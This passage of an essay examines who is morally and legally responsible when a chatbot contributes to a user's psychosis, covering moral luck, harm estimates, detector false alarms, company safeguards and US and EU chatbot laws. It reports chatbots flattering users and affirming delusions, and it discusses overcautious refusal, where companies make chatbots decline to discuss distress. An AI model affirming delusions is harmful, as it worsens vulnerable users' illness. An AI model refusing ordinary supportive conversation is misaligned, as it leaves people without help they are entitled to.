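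Accepting the excuse that harm would have happened anyway can encourage people to do it. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) describes an experiment by Falk and Szech in which people could take money in exchange for the death of a mouse. More people were willing when trading in a market than when deciding alone. In a market, a trader can tell himself that someone else will make the deal if he doesn't.

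### "Only a fragile person would have been hurt"

It seems unfair to blame people for things outside their control. Suppose a chatbot tells a thousand users that they have a special destiny, and 999 of them have a pleasant evening while one becomes psychotic. The company treated all of them identically and had no control over which of them was fragile, so it seems no more to blame for that user's conversation than for the others.

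Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the problem of moral luck famous in the 1970s. In the usual example, two drivers are equally careless, but a pedestrian steps in front of only one of them. We blame the driver who kills the pedestrian far more than the other, although they differ only in luck.

Some philosophers answer that we should ignore the luck and judge the two drivers alike. The natural way to do that is to blame both for driving carelessly. By the same reasoning, the company would be to blame for how it treated all thousand users, including the 999 who enjoyed the replies. To escape blame altogether, it would have to show that the replies were reasonable.

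Luck also matters less at the scale of a large company. One driver with bad brakes may get home safely, but a bus company that sends out 100,000 buses with bad brakes will kill people. It can't blame bad luck for those deaths, because luck only affects which passengers die. Likewise, an engineer who worked on one small feature may have been unlucky in its effects, but the company that released it to hundreds of millions of people was not.

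The excuse also tends to make vulnerability sound like the victim's fault. The man's vulnerability helps to explain why he fell ill when others didn't, but it does not by itself put him at fault. He did not choose to have a brother with schizophrenia, and he had no duty to be robust. His vulnerability would count against him only if he knew about the danger and could reasonably have avoided it, and even then his illness would gradually have weakened his ability to avoid it.

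This excuse should protect some companies. A company that tests its product properly, responds well to signs of illness and still contributes to a rare crisis has done nothing blameworthy. Williams thought that a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel a regret different from a bystander's, and that we would think less of him if he didn't. Such a company need not confess to wrongdoing, but it should explain to the family what happened and help to find out why.

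### Who else is responsible

So far the invented case has involved one company. Suppose instead that a developer built the model and a second company, the deployer, sold it in an app as a "spiritual guide". Suppose also that the man saw a doctor about his sleep in the second week, and that his flatmate noticed him muttering about a mission.

| Who | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
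|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model agrees too readily, especially in long conversations | How the model replies in every app that uses it |
| Deployer | The app attracts people with unusual spiritual beliefs | The chatbot's persona, memory and limits on use |
| Doctor | He slept badly and had a brother with schizophrenia | Whether anyone asked what he did at night |
| Flatmate | He was muttering about a mission | How soon someone got him help |
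| The man | At first, that he was exhausted and talking to software | Less each week, as he became more ill |

The developer and the deployer had the most control, and they might blame each other. The developer could say that it never meant its model to be a guru, and the deployer could say that it never trained the model to flatter people. Both could be right and still be at fault if the developer knew how such apps used its model and the deployer never tested it on a user with delusions.

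How much responsibility the doctor bears depends on what doctors could be expected to ask at the time. The flatmate deserves more sympathy than the table may suggest, because he had no training and a chatbot can turn people against those around them. If the chatbot had told the man that his flatmate was an enemy, it would be perverse to blame the flatmate for failing to get through to him.

Users bear some responsibility. A healthy man who tells a chatbot to stop disagreeing with him has contributed to what follows. But companies and commentators can easily exaggerate the user's share. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can fall on the user when people treat a system as autonomous. *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, a letter responding to an article by Pierre and colleagues, objects to treating education as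 the main remedy. It argues that companies encourage people to regard chatbots as superhuman, so users who come to trust them like oracles have not simply misunderstood the product. This argument is persuasive about advertising and design, though warning users can still be worthwhile.

Blame doesn't have to be divided among the parties the way compensation does, where the payments should add up to the loss. Wu and Gerstenberg cite the philosopher Alex Kaiserman for the view that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, for example, each is fully responsible for the murder. Likewise, the doctor's mistake may be serious, but that doesn't make the company's conduct any better.

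People may even be morally responsible for things they did not cause, as the philosopher Sartorio argues in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*. Suppose the man would have seen a psychiatrist only if both the chatbot and his flatmate had urged him to, and neither did. Neither failure made a difference, given the other. On a view like Sartorio's, the flatmate and the company cannot each excuse themselves by pointing to the other's failure.

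### Whether shares of causation fix shares of blame

In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein shows how hard it is to apply Proportionality, the principle that parties should be blamed in proportion to how much each contributed to a harm. In one of her cases, two assassins shoot a man at the same time, and either bullet would have been enough to kill him. In another, the victim is unusually hardy, and it takes both bullets to kill him.

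Contributing more to a death could mean coming closer to being sufficient for it. On that reading, which Kaiserman accepts, each assassin contributes more in the first case, where his bullet alone was enough to kill. If it instead means coming closer to being necessary, each contributes more in the second case, because the hardy victim would have lived if either assassin had stayed at home. Bernstein finds no principled way to choose between the two readings.

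The same conflict arises with chatbots. Suppose two men each use cannabis and a chatbot. Either one alone would have made the first man psychotic, but the second man is hardier and becomes psychotic only because he used both. The chatbot's company is more responsible for the fragile man's illness on the first measure, which is the opposite of what the excuse about fragility implies, and more responsible for the hardier man's illness on the second. On both measures, its responsibility differs between the two men, even though it sent them the same replies and knew the same about each.

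In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio concludes from such conflicts that one thing is never more of a cause than another. She compares the black beans and the cilantro in a bean dish. The beans make up more of the dish, but any beans would do, while nothing else tastes like cilantro. She thinks it makes no sense to ask which contributes more overall.

That seems too strong, since scientists and ordinary people constantly rank causes and find it useful. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) defends the practice with a large body of psychological research. In one study, people judged how far several businesses had caused pollution. The more businesses there were, the less causal people considered each one, even when they were completely confident that it was a cause. Illari and colleagues see no harm in having several measures of causal contribution,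 as long as each is useful.

But they agree with Sartorio that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. This agreement matters more here than the dispute. An expert who testifies that the chats were "30% of the cause" may be saying something useful about how to prevent the next case, but nobody can infer from that testimony that the company deserves 30% of the blame.

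### Whether the chatbot itself can be responsible

Saying that a chatbot encouraged someone doesn't establish that it is to blame, just as saying that a storm killed someone doesn't make the storm blameworthy. Blame makes sense for someone who can understand that what they did was wrong and could have acted on that understanding. Chatbots can discuss right and wrong fluently, but there is no good evidence that they understand guilt in the way blame requires. Retraining a model that behaves badly is closer to repairing a car's brakes than to punishing its driver. Blame might some day make sense for a system with a different kind of mind.

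If the chatbot can't be responsible and nobody could have predicted its reply, perhaps nobody is responsible for the harm. Andreas Matthias made this worry famous in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that the makers of learning machines can no longer predict how their machines will behave, and so can't fairly be held responsible for what the machines do. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

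The gap is narrower than this for chatbots. No engineer could have predicted the sentence that convinced the man, but a developer can predict that a model trained to please people will sometimes agree with nonsense. A drunk driver can't predict whom he will hit and may not be in control when he does, but we hold him responsible because he chose to drink and then drive. The developer likewise chose how to train and test the model and when to release it.

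A responsibility gap may remain for harms that no reasonable test would have revealed. Oimann and Tollon point out that people who argue about such gaps often talk past each other because they start from different assumptions about what responsibility is. But some harms have always been nobody's fault, as when a careful surgeon's patient dies. A company should not be able to avoid responsibility by testing less, so not knowing about a harm should excuse it only if it tried to find out.

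### How people judge harm to someone already doomed

Experiments suggest that people judge harm differently when the victim was going to suffer anyway. Moore, Clark and Kane (2008), in *Who Shalt Not Kill?*, gave people 24 dilemmas and asked how appropriate it would be to kill one person to save others. The answers depended on whether the victim's death was inevitable, how physically direct the killing was, whether the person judging was also in danger, and whether the killing was intentional. In five further experiments, *How the Source, Inevitability and Means of Bringing About Harm Interact* found that people thought it more permissible to harm someone for a greater good if it left that person no worse off.

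When killing a doomed person would save others, taking that person's fate into account seems more like insight than bias. If a man is certain to die within minutes, and killing him now would save five others, refusing lets the five die and gives him only a few more minutes of life. His fate is a good reason for the decision because the person deciding knows about it in advance and other people benefit.

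The invented man's case has none of these features. His later illness was not certain, the company knew nothing about it, and making him ill in March saved nobody. It is probably a mistake to carry the intuition over from the dilemmas and judge the company less harshly because he was "going to get ill anyway".

We also can't settle the matter by asking clever people. Moore, Clark and Kane found that people who scored higher on working memory tests considered certain types of killing more appropriate and judged more consistently. But people can apply a bad principle consistently, so their consistency doesn't show that they are right.

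Wu and Gerstenberg's experiments show how easily judgements about causation can be mistaken for judgements about blame. The researchers described villages where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor had built a ship together, and asked participants how responsible each was for the success. The more easily the village could have replaced someone, the less responsible participants thought he was. All the outcomes were good, so the experiments did not test blame directly, though the researchers expect blame to follow the same pattern.

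They also asked about gears in a machine and got much the same answers as for the craftsmen. Nobody thinks a gear deserves moral credit, so the participants were probably judging how much each part mattered to the result. A juror who hears that a chatbot was easily replaceable, or that its user was already likely to fall ill, may make the same judgement and mistake it for a judgement of the company's conduct.

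## Setting safety thresholds for vulnerable users

A company can decide how its chatbot should respond to a user who says he is the chosen one without knowing whether an earlier user who said the same thing would have fallen ill anyway. A jury has to decide what happened to one person, while a developer or regulator chooses a rule for millions of people, most of whom will never be in danger. That rule can be good even if nobody ever identifies the people it saved.

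A safety threshold is the level of risk, or the sign of danger in a conversation, at which a developer or regulator requires the system to act differently. To set one, they need to estimate the harm to expect across all users and the drawbacks of reducing it.

### Adding up the expected harm

The expected harm of a chatbot to a group of users is

harm = (*N* × *Y*) + (*H* × *T*) + *S*

Here *N* is the number of new cases, and *Y* is the number of years of illness in each. *H* is the number of hastened cases, and *T* is how many years early each one came. *S* is any added severity, converted into years of illness.

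Suppose that among a million users, a chatbot causes 20 new cases of illness lasting 20 years each and hastens another 80 by two years each. The new cases add 400 years of illness and the hastened ones add 160, for a total of 560. This assumes that an illness that starts two years early does not also end two years early. If the chatbot also made 100 existing illnesses 50% worse for two years, that would add the equivalent of another 100 years of illness.

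If we count only new cases, we miss 160 of the 560 years of illness. Counting all cases equally gives too much weight to the hastened ones, which are four fifths of the cases but less than a third of the harm. Either mistake could mislead a developer who has to choose between preventing 10 of the new cases and preventing all 80 of the hastened ones. The second option looks eight times as good if all cases count equally, and seems to have no benefit if only new cases count. In years of illness prevented, the two are fairly close, at 200 for the first and 160 for the second.

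Nobody knows how many real cases involve new harm and how many involve harm that would have happened later anyway, but a developer may not need to know this to set a safety threshold. The table is based on the assumptions that safer replies would prevent half the harm and that a year of illness costs $50,000, as in the hypothetical man's lawsuit.

| If the 100 cases are | Years of illness | Value of safer replies, per user |
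|---|---|---|
| All hastened by two years | 200 | $5 |
| 20 new and 80 hastened | 560 | $14 |
| All new | 2,000 | $50 |

Safer replies are worth adopting if they cost less than $5 per user, counting any annoyance to users, even if every crisis would have happened later anyway. If there is only a 50% chance that chatbots contribute to such crises at all, the limit falls to $2.50 per user. Whether a crisis is new or hastened can change an award of damages by hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it affects the choice of precautions only when they are expensive.

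A fair total would also subtract the crises that the chatbot averts or delays. If it delayed 100 illnesses by two years each, the net harm would fall from 560 years to 360. This benefit is relevant to whether anyone should offer the chatbot at all, but it is a poor reason to keep a dangerous feature unless that feature produces the benefit.

### How many users must change to prevent one case

Epidemiologists sometimes express this kind of estimate as a "number needed to prevent", the number of people who would have to give up an exposure to prevent one case. *If cannabis caused schizophrenia* (Hickman, Vickerman and colleagues, 2009) calculates this number for England and Wales, assuming that cannabis does cause the illness.

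About 2,800 men aged 20 to 24 would have to give up heavy cannabis use to prevent one case of schizophrenia in a year, with a plausible range of about 2,000 to 4,500. Among women aged 35 to 39, the figure is nearly 10,900. Preventing one case of psychosis of any kind would take fewer people, 1,360 among the young men. The figures are four or five times higher for light users.

A government would have to reach even more people. If a campaign persuaded one heavy user in ten to stop, it would have to reach 28,000 young men to prevent one case of schizophrenia. In the University of Bristol's *Re-classification of cannabis will have minimal impact on incidence of psychosis* (2009), Hickman said there were many good reasons to prevent cannabis use but that "focusing on schizophrenia may have been misguided".

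The hypothetical chatbot looks even less promising as a target for prevention by this measure. With 100 cases per million users, 10,000 people would have to stop using it to prevent or delay one case, and 50,000 to prevent one new case. But whether these numbers are too high depends on what each person has to give up. Someone has to persuade a cannabis user to give up something he enjoys, whereas a chatbot user may only have to do without some flattery, which the company can remove for all million users in an afternoon. It is worth 10,000 people each losing a few compliments to keep one of them well, but it may not be worth taking away a chatbot that was helping them with depression.

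Like the attributable shares for cannabis, this measure does not separate new cases from hastened ones.

Hall suggests ways to reduce the harm from legal cannabis without banning it, such as capping its THC content and limiting the number of shops. The equivalent for chatbots would be to limit how strongly they affirm delusions, while leaving people free to use them as much as they like.

### The average user and the most susceptible

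Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and all 100 cases of harm occur among 10,000 susceptible users. The average risk is 1 in 10,000, but each susceptible user faces a risk of 1 in 100. A regulator who allowed an average risk of up to 1 in 5,000 would approve the chatbot, while one who insisted that no group face a risk above 1 in 1,000 would reject it. They would agree about the total harm but disagree about whether a small benefit to the other 990,000 users can justify a serious danger to the susceptible ones.

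Protecting the most susceptible people is easy to justify when everyone else gives up little, as with limits on flashing images. In December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* showed red and blue flashing rapidly for several seconds, and nearly 700 Japanese viewers, most of them children, went to hospital. About 1 person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing light can set off a seizure. Yet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites, allow no more than three flashes in any second unless the flashes are small or faint, and British broadcasting rules are similar.

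These limits apply to all viewers because a broadcaster can't know who is watching. They make some explosions less exciting, and editors have to tone down footage of press photographers' flashes or add a warning. They don't protect everyone, since a few people react to slower flashes or to striped patterns. Many of the children in 1997 had never had a seizure before, and some might have had their first one later anyway, perhaps from sunlight flickering through trees. Regulators did not need to identify those children before limiting the flashes.

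The American warning on antidepressants had worse unintended effects. In 2004 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pooled 24 trials covering more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those who took an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those who took a placebo, which is one additional case for every 50 patients treated. No one in the trials died by suicide. The FDA ordered makers to print a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and in 2007 extended the warning to people aged 18 to 24. It did so even though the trials lasted only weeks or months and could not show whether the patients who became suicidal on the drug would have become suicidal later without it.

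Doctors then prescribed fewer antidepressants. Christine Lu and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* in 2014 that, compared with the earlier trend, use among adolescents fell by about 31% and their poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22%. Use also fell by about 15% among older adults, whom the warning did not cover. The researchers took the poisonings as a sign of suicide attempts, but critics doubted that they were a good measure, and the number of suicides did not change detectably. Still, with such a large fall in treatment, some of the patients who went without it must have needed it.

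The flash limit removed the dangerous feature and left the programmes on air, whereas the boxed warning left the drug unchanged and relied on worried parents and doctors to weigh the danger correctly. Training a model not to affirm delusions resembles the flash limit. Adding an alarming label, or barring anyone with a psychiatric history, resembles the boxed warning, and a developer that does either should expect some people to lose help they need.

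Barring people with a diagnosis would not work well in any case. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance for the industry, notes that many people who rely on chatbots for mental health support have no diagnosis or have never had treatment. The invented man had no diagnosis either. Age is easier to establish than predisposition, which is one reason companies make special rules for young users. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

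### Why most alarms are false

A developer can look for signs of a crisis and respond to those rather than treat all users alike, but this is difficult because crises are rare.

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the same share of a million users were in crisis, that would be 700 people. A detector with 90% sensitivity would flag 90% of them, or 630, and miss 70. If its specificity were 99%, it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,300 users, or 9,993 people. Only about 6% of the people it flagged would be in crisis.

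| Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point in a footnote and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. The company accepts some false alarms because it would otherwise miss too many people.

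The table is optimistic because it keeps sensitivity at 90% throughout. A developer usually reduces false alarms by requiring stronger signs of a crisis, which makes the detector miss more real ones. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI reported that some harmful content got through because its classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds.

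A second check can reduce false alarms. If another detector with the same accuracy examined only the 10,623 people flagged by the first, it would keep 567 of the true alarms and about 100 of the false ones, so 85% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But this assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, and some writing, such as a novelist's draft of a mad prophet's diary, would probably trigger false alarms in both.

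People can also do the second check if there are few enough alarms. On a service with a billion weekly users, the first detector would produce more than ten million alarms a week. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 44,000 full-time staff. If the second detector filtered the alarms first, reading the rest would take about 2,800.

Clinicians who rated the same chatbot replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts would not settle every case. A company that wants 99% specificity first has to decide whose judgement counts as correct.

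### Matching the response to the error rate

The first detector raises about 16 false alarms for every true one, so an automatic response is worth making if it helps a person in crisis more than 16 times as much as it harms someone who is not. A plainer tone easily meets this threshold because a healthy user loses almost nothing. Sending the police falls far short of it, since they would visit about 16 people who were in no danger for each one who was.

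| Response | What a false alarm costs | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Stop affirming the belief | A less flattering conversation | One alarm |
| Suggest sleep or a break | Mild annoyance | One alarm, or very long use |
| Suggest a doctor or crisis line | Some people feel dismissed | Clearer signs, or a second alarm |
| Stop a role-play or switch off memory | Lost work or companionship | Signs that persist for days |
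| Have a trained person read the chat | Loss of privacy | A second check and signs of serious danger |
| Alert a contact the user has chosen | Embarrassment, perhaps a family quarrel | Agreement from a human reviewer |
| Call emergency services | A frightening visit, perhaps detention | Specific evidence of immediate danger |

Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend a similar progression, with break prompts and "sleep nudges" for very intensive use and quick access to human help when signs of a crisis appear. They also want the chatbot to explain when and why a safeguard has been activated, which should make false alarms less confusing.

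In the invented man's case, the chatbot could have stopped encouraging him on the first night he mentioned being chosen and suggested that he get some sleep. If he was still saying it a week later, at four in the morning, it could have urged him to see a doctor. These steps don't depend on his 60% chance of falling ill anyway, which the company could not have known. A higher chance would have been a reason to act sooner, because his messages would have been less likely to be a false alarm.

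### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In October 2025 OpenAI revised it to say that models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress, respond safely to possible signs of delusion or mania, and respect users' relationships with other people. This threshold is sensibly low, since the model should stop affirming an ungrounded belief when it may be linked to distress, without having to diagnose anyone first.

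On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, 92% of the new GPT-5's replies passed the company's automated test, compared with 27% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable replies. This is a much smaller improvement but better evidence, because a company can train a model to satisfy its own automated test. The blog post *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* criticises many details of the new rules but concludes that a clumsy attempt is better than none.

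OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stronger response. An adult user can name one other adult whom the company may alert. If automated monitoring finds talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may contact that person, and trained staff then review the conversation, within an hour if possible. If they agree that the danger is serious, the contact gets a brief message without any extracts from the chat. The most intrusive step rightly comes last. But the system covers only self-harm, so it would not have helped the invented man unless he had also talked of hurting himself. Users can also remove the contact at any time, and someone who starts to believe that his family is plotting against him might do so.

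Anthropic's published protocol for its chatbot Claude also focuses on suicide and self-harm. When a classifier detects either subject, a banner appears with links to crisis services, even if the user is writing fiction or asking how to help a friend. Such a broad trigger is reasonable for a banner, which users can ignore, but would be a poor one for a phone call.

In Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users*, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk and refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on related subjects. In longer simulated conversations, it responded appropriately 86% of the time. When testers gave it real conversations in which an older model might already have been too agreeable, it changed course appropriately in only 10% of cases, compared with 37% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

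Anthropic attributes that gap to a trade-off between warmth and disagreement. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive. The 30-day test described earlier fits that explanation, since Haiku told the imaginary user on day 3 to stop talking to it. Both companies have since released newer models, but they still have to choose between annoying some healthy users and failing some ill ones.

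The reasoning in this section is closest to that in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct it wants from the model. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them. A reply may be wrong if it would gravely harm one person in a thousand, even if it is harmless to the rest.

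The constitution also lists considerations for weighing a possible harm, including how likely and severe it is, whether it can be undone, whether Claude would be its direct cause, and how vulnerable the people involved are. Claude should take more care in consumer apps, for example, because vulnerable people are more likely to be using them. Another consideration is counterfactual impact, meaning how much difference Claude's help would make, so a request for freely available information counts as less dangerous.

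Discounting for counterfactual impact makes sense for facts. If a user can find the normal dose of a medicine on its packet, little changes when a chatbot repeats it. The discount should not extend to affirmation. The invented man could not have found a library book that confirmed he was the chosen one and answered each of his doubts at four in the morning. The discount also does not cover people who were going to fall ill anyway, because it depends on what a user could get elsewhere, not on what would later have happened to their health. The constitution does not mention hastening harm, but its emphasis on vulnerability suggests taking more care with such people.

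### What the laws require

California passed the first broad American law on companion chatbots. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines them as systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. To offer one, an operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user every three hours to take a break and remind them that they are not talking to a person.

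From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. That figure will be hard to interpret, because a company with a worse detector might report more referrals. If a company made a referral at every alarm from the detector described above, it would make 10,623 per million users in a single week, only 630 of them to people in crisis.

Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in 2026, which take effect in January 2027. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares them with California's. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, Oregon requires additional intervention based on clinical best practice, but does not specify what kind. Washington requires operators to tell all users at the start that the chatbot is not human, and to repeat this every three hours, or every hour for minors. Washington's law also covers eating disorders.

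These laws would have helped the invented man very little, because he was an adult and was not suicidal. Washington's reminder that he is not talking to a human might even have made things worse, because a man who thinks he is receiving messages from heaven already believes that.

New York went further in October 2026, though only for minors. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that companies may not offer minors chatbots that pretend to be human, build emotional dependency or encourage self-harm, and the state can seek up to $25,000 for a violation. The law forbids 12 categories of features, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California had adopted its own rules for children in September. They require annual risk assessments and independent audits, according to Xinhua, and limit children's chatbot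 sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

The European Union has the rule that fits vulnerable adults best. Article 5 of its AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers systems that have this effect as well as those that aim at it, so good intentions alone are not a defence. But a court would have to decide whether an agreeable chatbot "exploits" anyone, and whether the hypothetical man, who at first had only bad sleep and a brother with schizophrenia, had a disability.

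None of these laws mentions hastening. Whether they cover it depends on what sets them off.

| Law | What breaches it | Whether a hastened crisis counts |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, safety duties | Having no protocol, or not following it | No crisis has to occur |
| California SB 243, private lawsuits | A violation that injures someone | Probably, but the text leaves it to the courts |
| New York's law on minors | Offering a forbidden feature | No crisis has to occur |
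| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Exploitation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Probably, if the hastening is significant |

A law that prohibits a kind of conduct equally protects people whose illness the conduct would hasten and people who would otherwise have stayed healthy, because no one has to determine who belongs to which group. Requiring proof of injury brings back all the difficulties of attributing harm in an individual case. SB 243 reduces them by setting minimum damages of $1,000 per violation, so a claimant who proves some injury does not have to prove how large it was.

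### Whether liability makes chatbots worse

Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that several states now let individuals sue chatbot providers directly, whereas earlier AI laws mostly left enforcement to attorneys general. Critics mainly worry that companies will protect themselves by making their chatbots refuse to talk about distress.

Drawing on an article by the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh, Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues that companies can't predict which conversation will end in a lawsuit, so their chatbots will recite a crisis number at any sign of sadness, or end the chat. Many people already know about crisis lines and went to a chatbot because they wanted something else, so a reflexive referral can leave them feeling ashamed or hopeless. In one study of more than 1,000 people who used the companion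 app Replika, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide.

Suppose that, among a million users, a warm chatbot averts 30 suicidal crises and contributes to 10. The company can be sued over the 10 but gets no reward for the 30, so it will save money by making the chatbot refuse to discuss distress at all, even though its users will then have 20 more crises. Advice to companies already tends towards caution. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* warns operators that the closer a chatbot's behaviour comes to a forbidden category, the riskier it is to allow, especially over long use.

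The Replika figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the survey could not include anyone who had died. California's law requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Contrary to critics' fears, it does not require one at every mention of sadness or tell the operator to end the conversation. Anthropic's protocol combines a referral with continued support. Silence is not safe for a company either, because someone could sue over a refusal to respond, as Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* acknowledges.

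Courts can reduce the incentive to refuse by comparing a chatbot's reply with the one a well-designed chatbot would have given. Under that test, a curt refusal may look as careless as flattery. If courts instead ask whether the user would have been safer with no chatbot, a company can protect itself by making its product say nothing.

Techdirt would prefer a liability shield modelled on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Such a shield would encourage companies to try better ways of helping. But Section 230 also protects careless websites, and a similar rule would protect a company that knowingly released a chatbot that had failed its own tests. A better shield would cover only companies that test long conversations before release, publish how many crises they miss and how many false alarms they raise, and report serious harm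 when they learn of it.

Clearer standards would also help. Julia Smakman, a researcher writing for the American think tank CEPA, observes that courts have had decades to work out what a careful aircraft maker does but hardly any time to do the same for chatbots. The EU's revised product liability rules let a judge order a company to hand over technical information and, in very complex cases, make it disprove its liability. This gives companies a reason to keep good records of their tests. Under the same rules, a claimant with a psychological injury must still have a medically recognised illness.

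### Paternalism, privacy and trust

Most of the people a detector flags will be well, and adults have a right to strange beliefs. A woman who feels that God has a purpose for her does not want a chatbot to lecture her about psychosis. Choosing a mild response mostly addresses this objection. The chatbot can decline to confirm that she is a prophet without telling her that she is ill, and she remains free to believe it. Stronger responses do override people's wishes, and the fairest way to justify them is to ask for people's consent while they are well. A man with bipolar disorder might agree in advance that the chatbot should stop chatting after midnight and alert his sister if he starts talking about a mission. He might also want a delay of several days before he could cancel the arrangement.

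Privacy is harder to protect. A detector has to look across many conversations to spot a delusion that grows over weeks, and some false alarms will expose a healthy person's private conversations to a stranger. A developer can reduce this harm, but not eliminate it, by deleting data it does not need, keeping people out of the process until a second check confirms the alarm, and sharing no transcripts with the user's contacts. Someone who finds the remaining risk unacceptable could reasonably choose a service that only changes its tone and never involves a human reader, provided the service tells users so.

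Monitoring can also help fewer people if it makes them less honest. One user quoted by Techdirt credits ChatGPT with saving their life because they could admit to feeling suicidal without anyone calling the police. If fear of being reported led a third of the people in crisis to hide the signs, the detector would find 420 of them instead of 630. An intervention that worked half the time would then help 210 people, while a gentler one that worked 40% of the time but didn't lead anyone to hide the signs would help 252.
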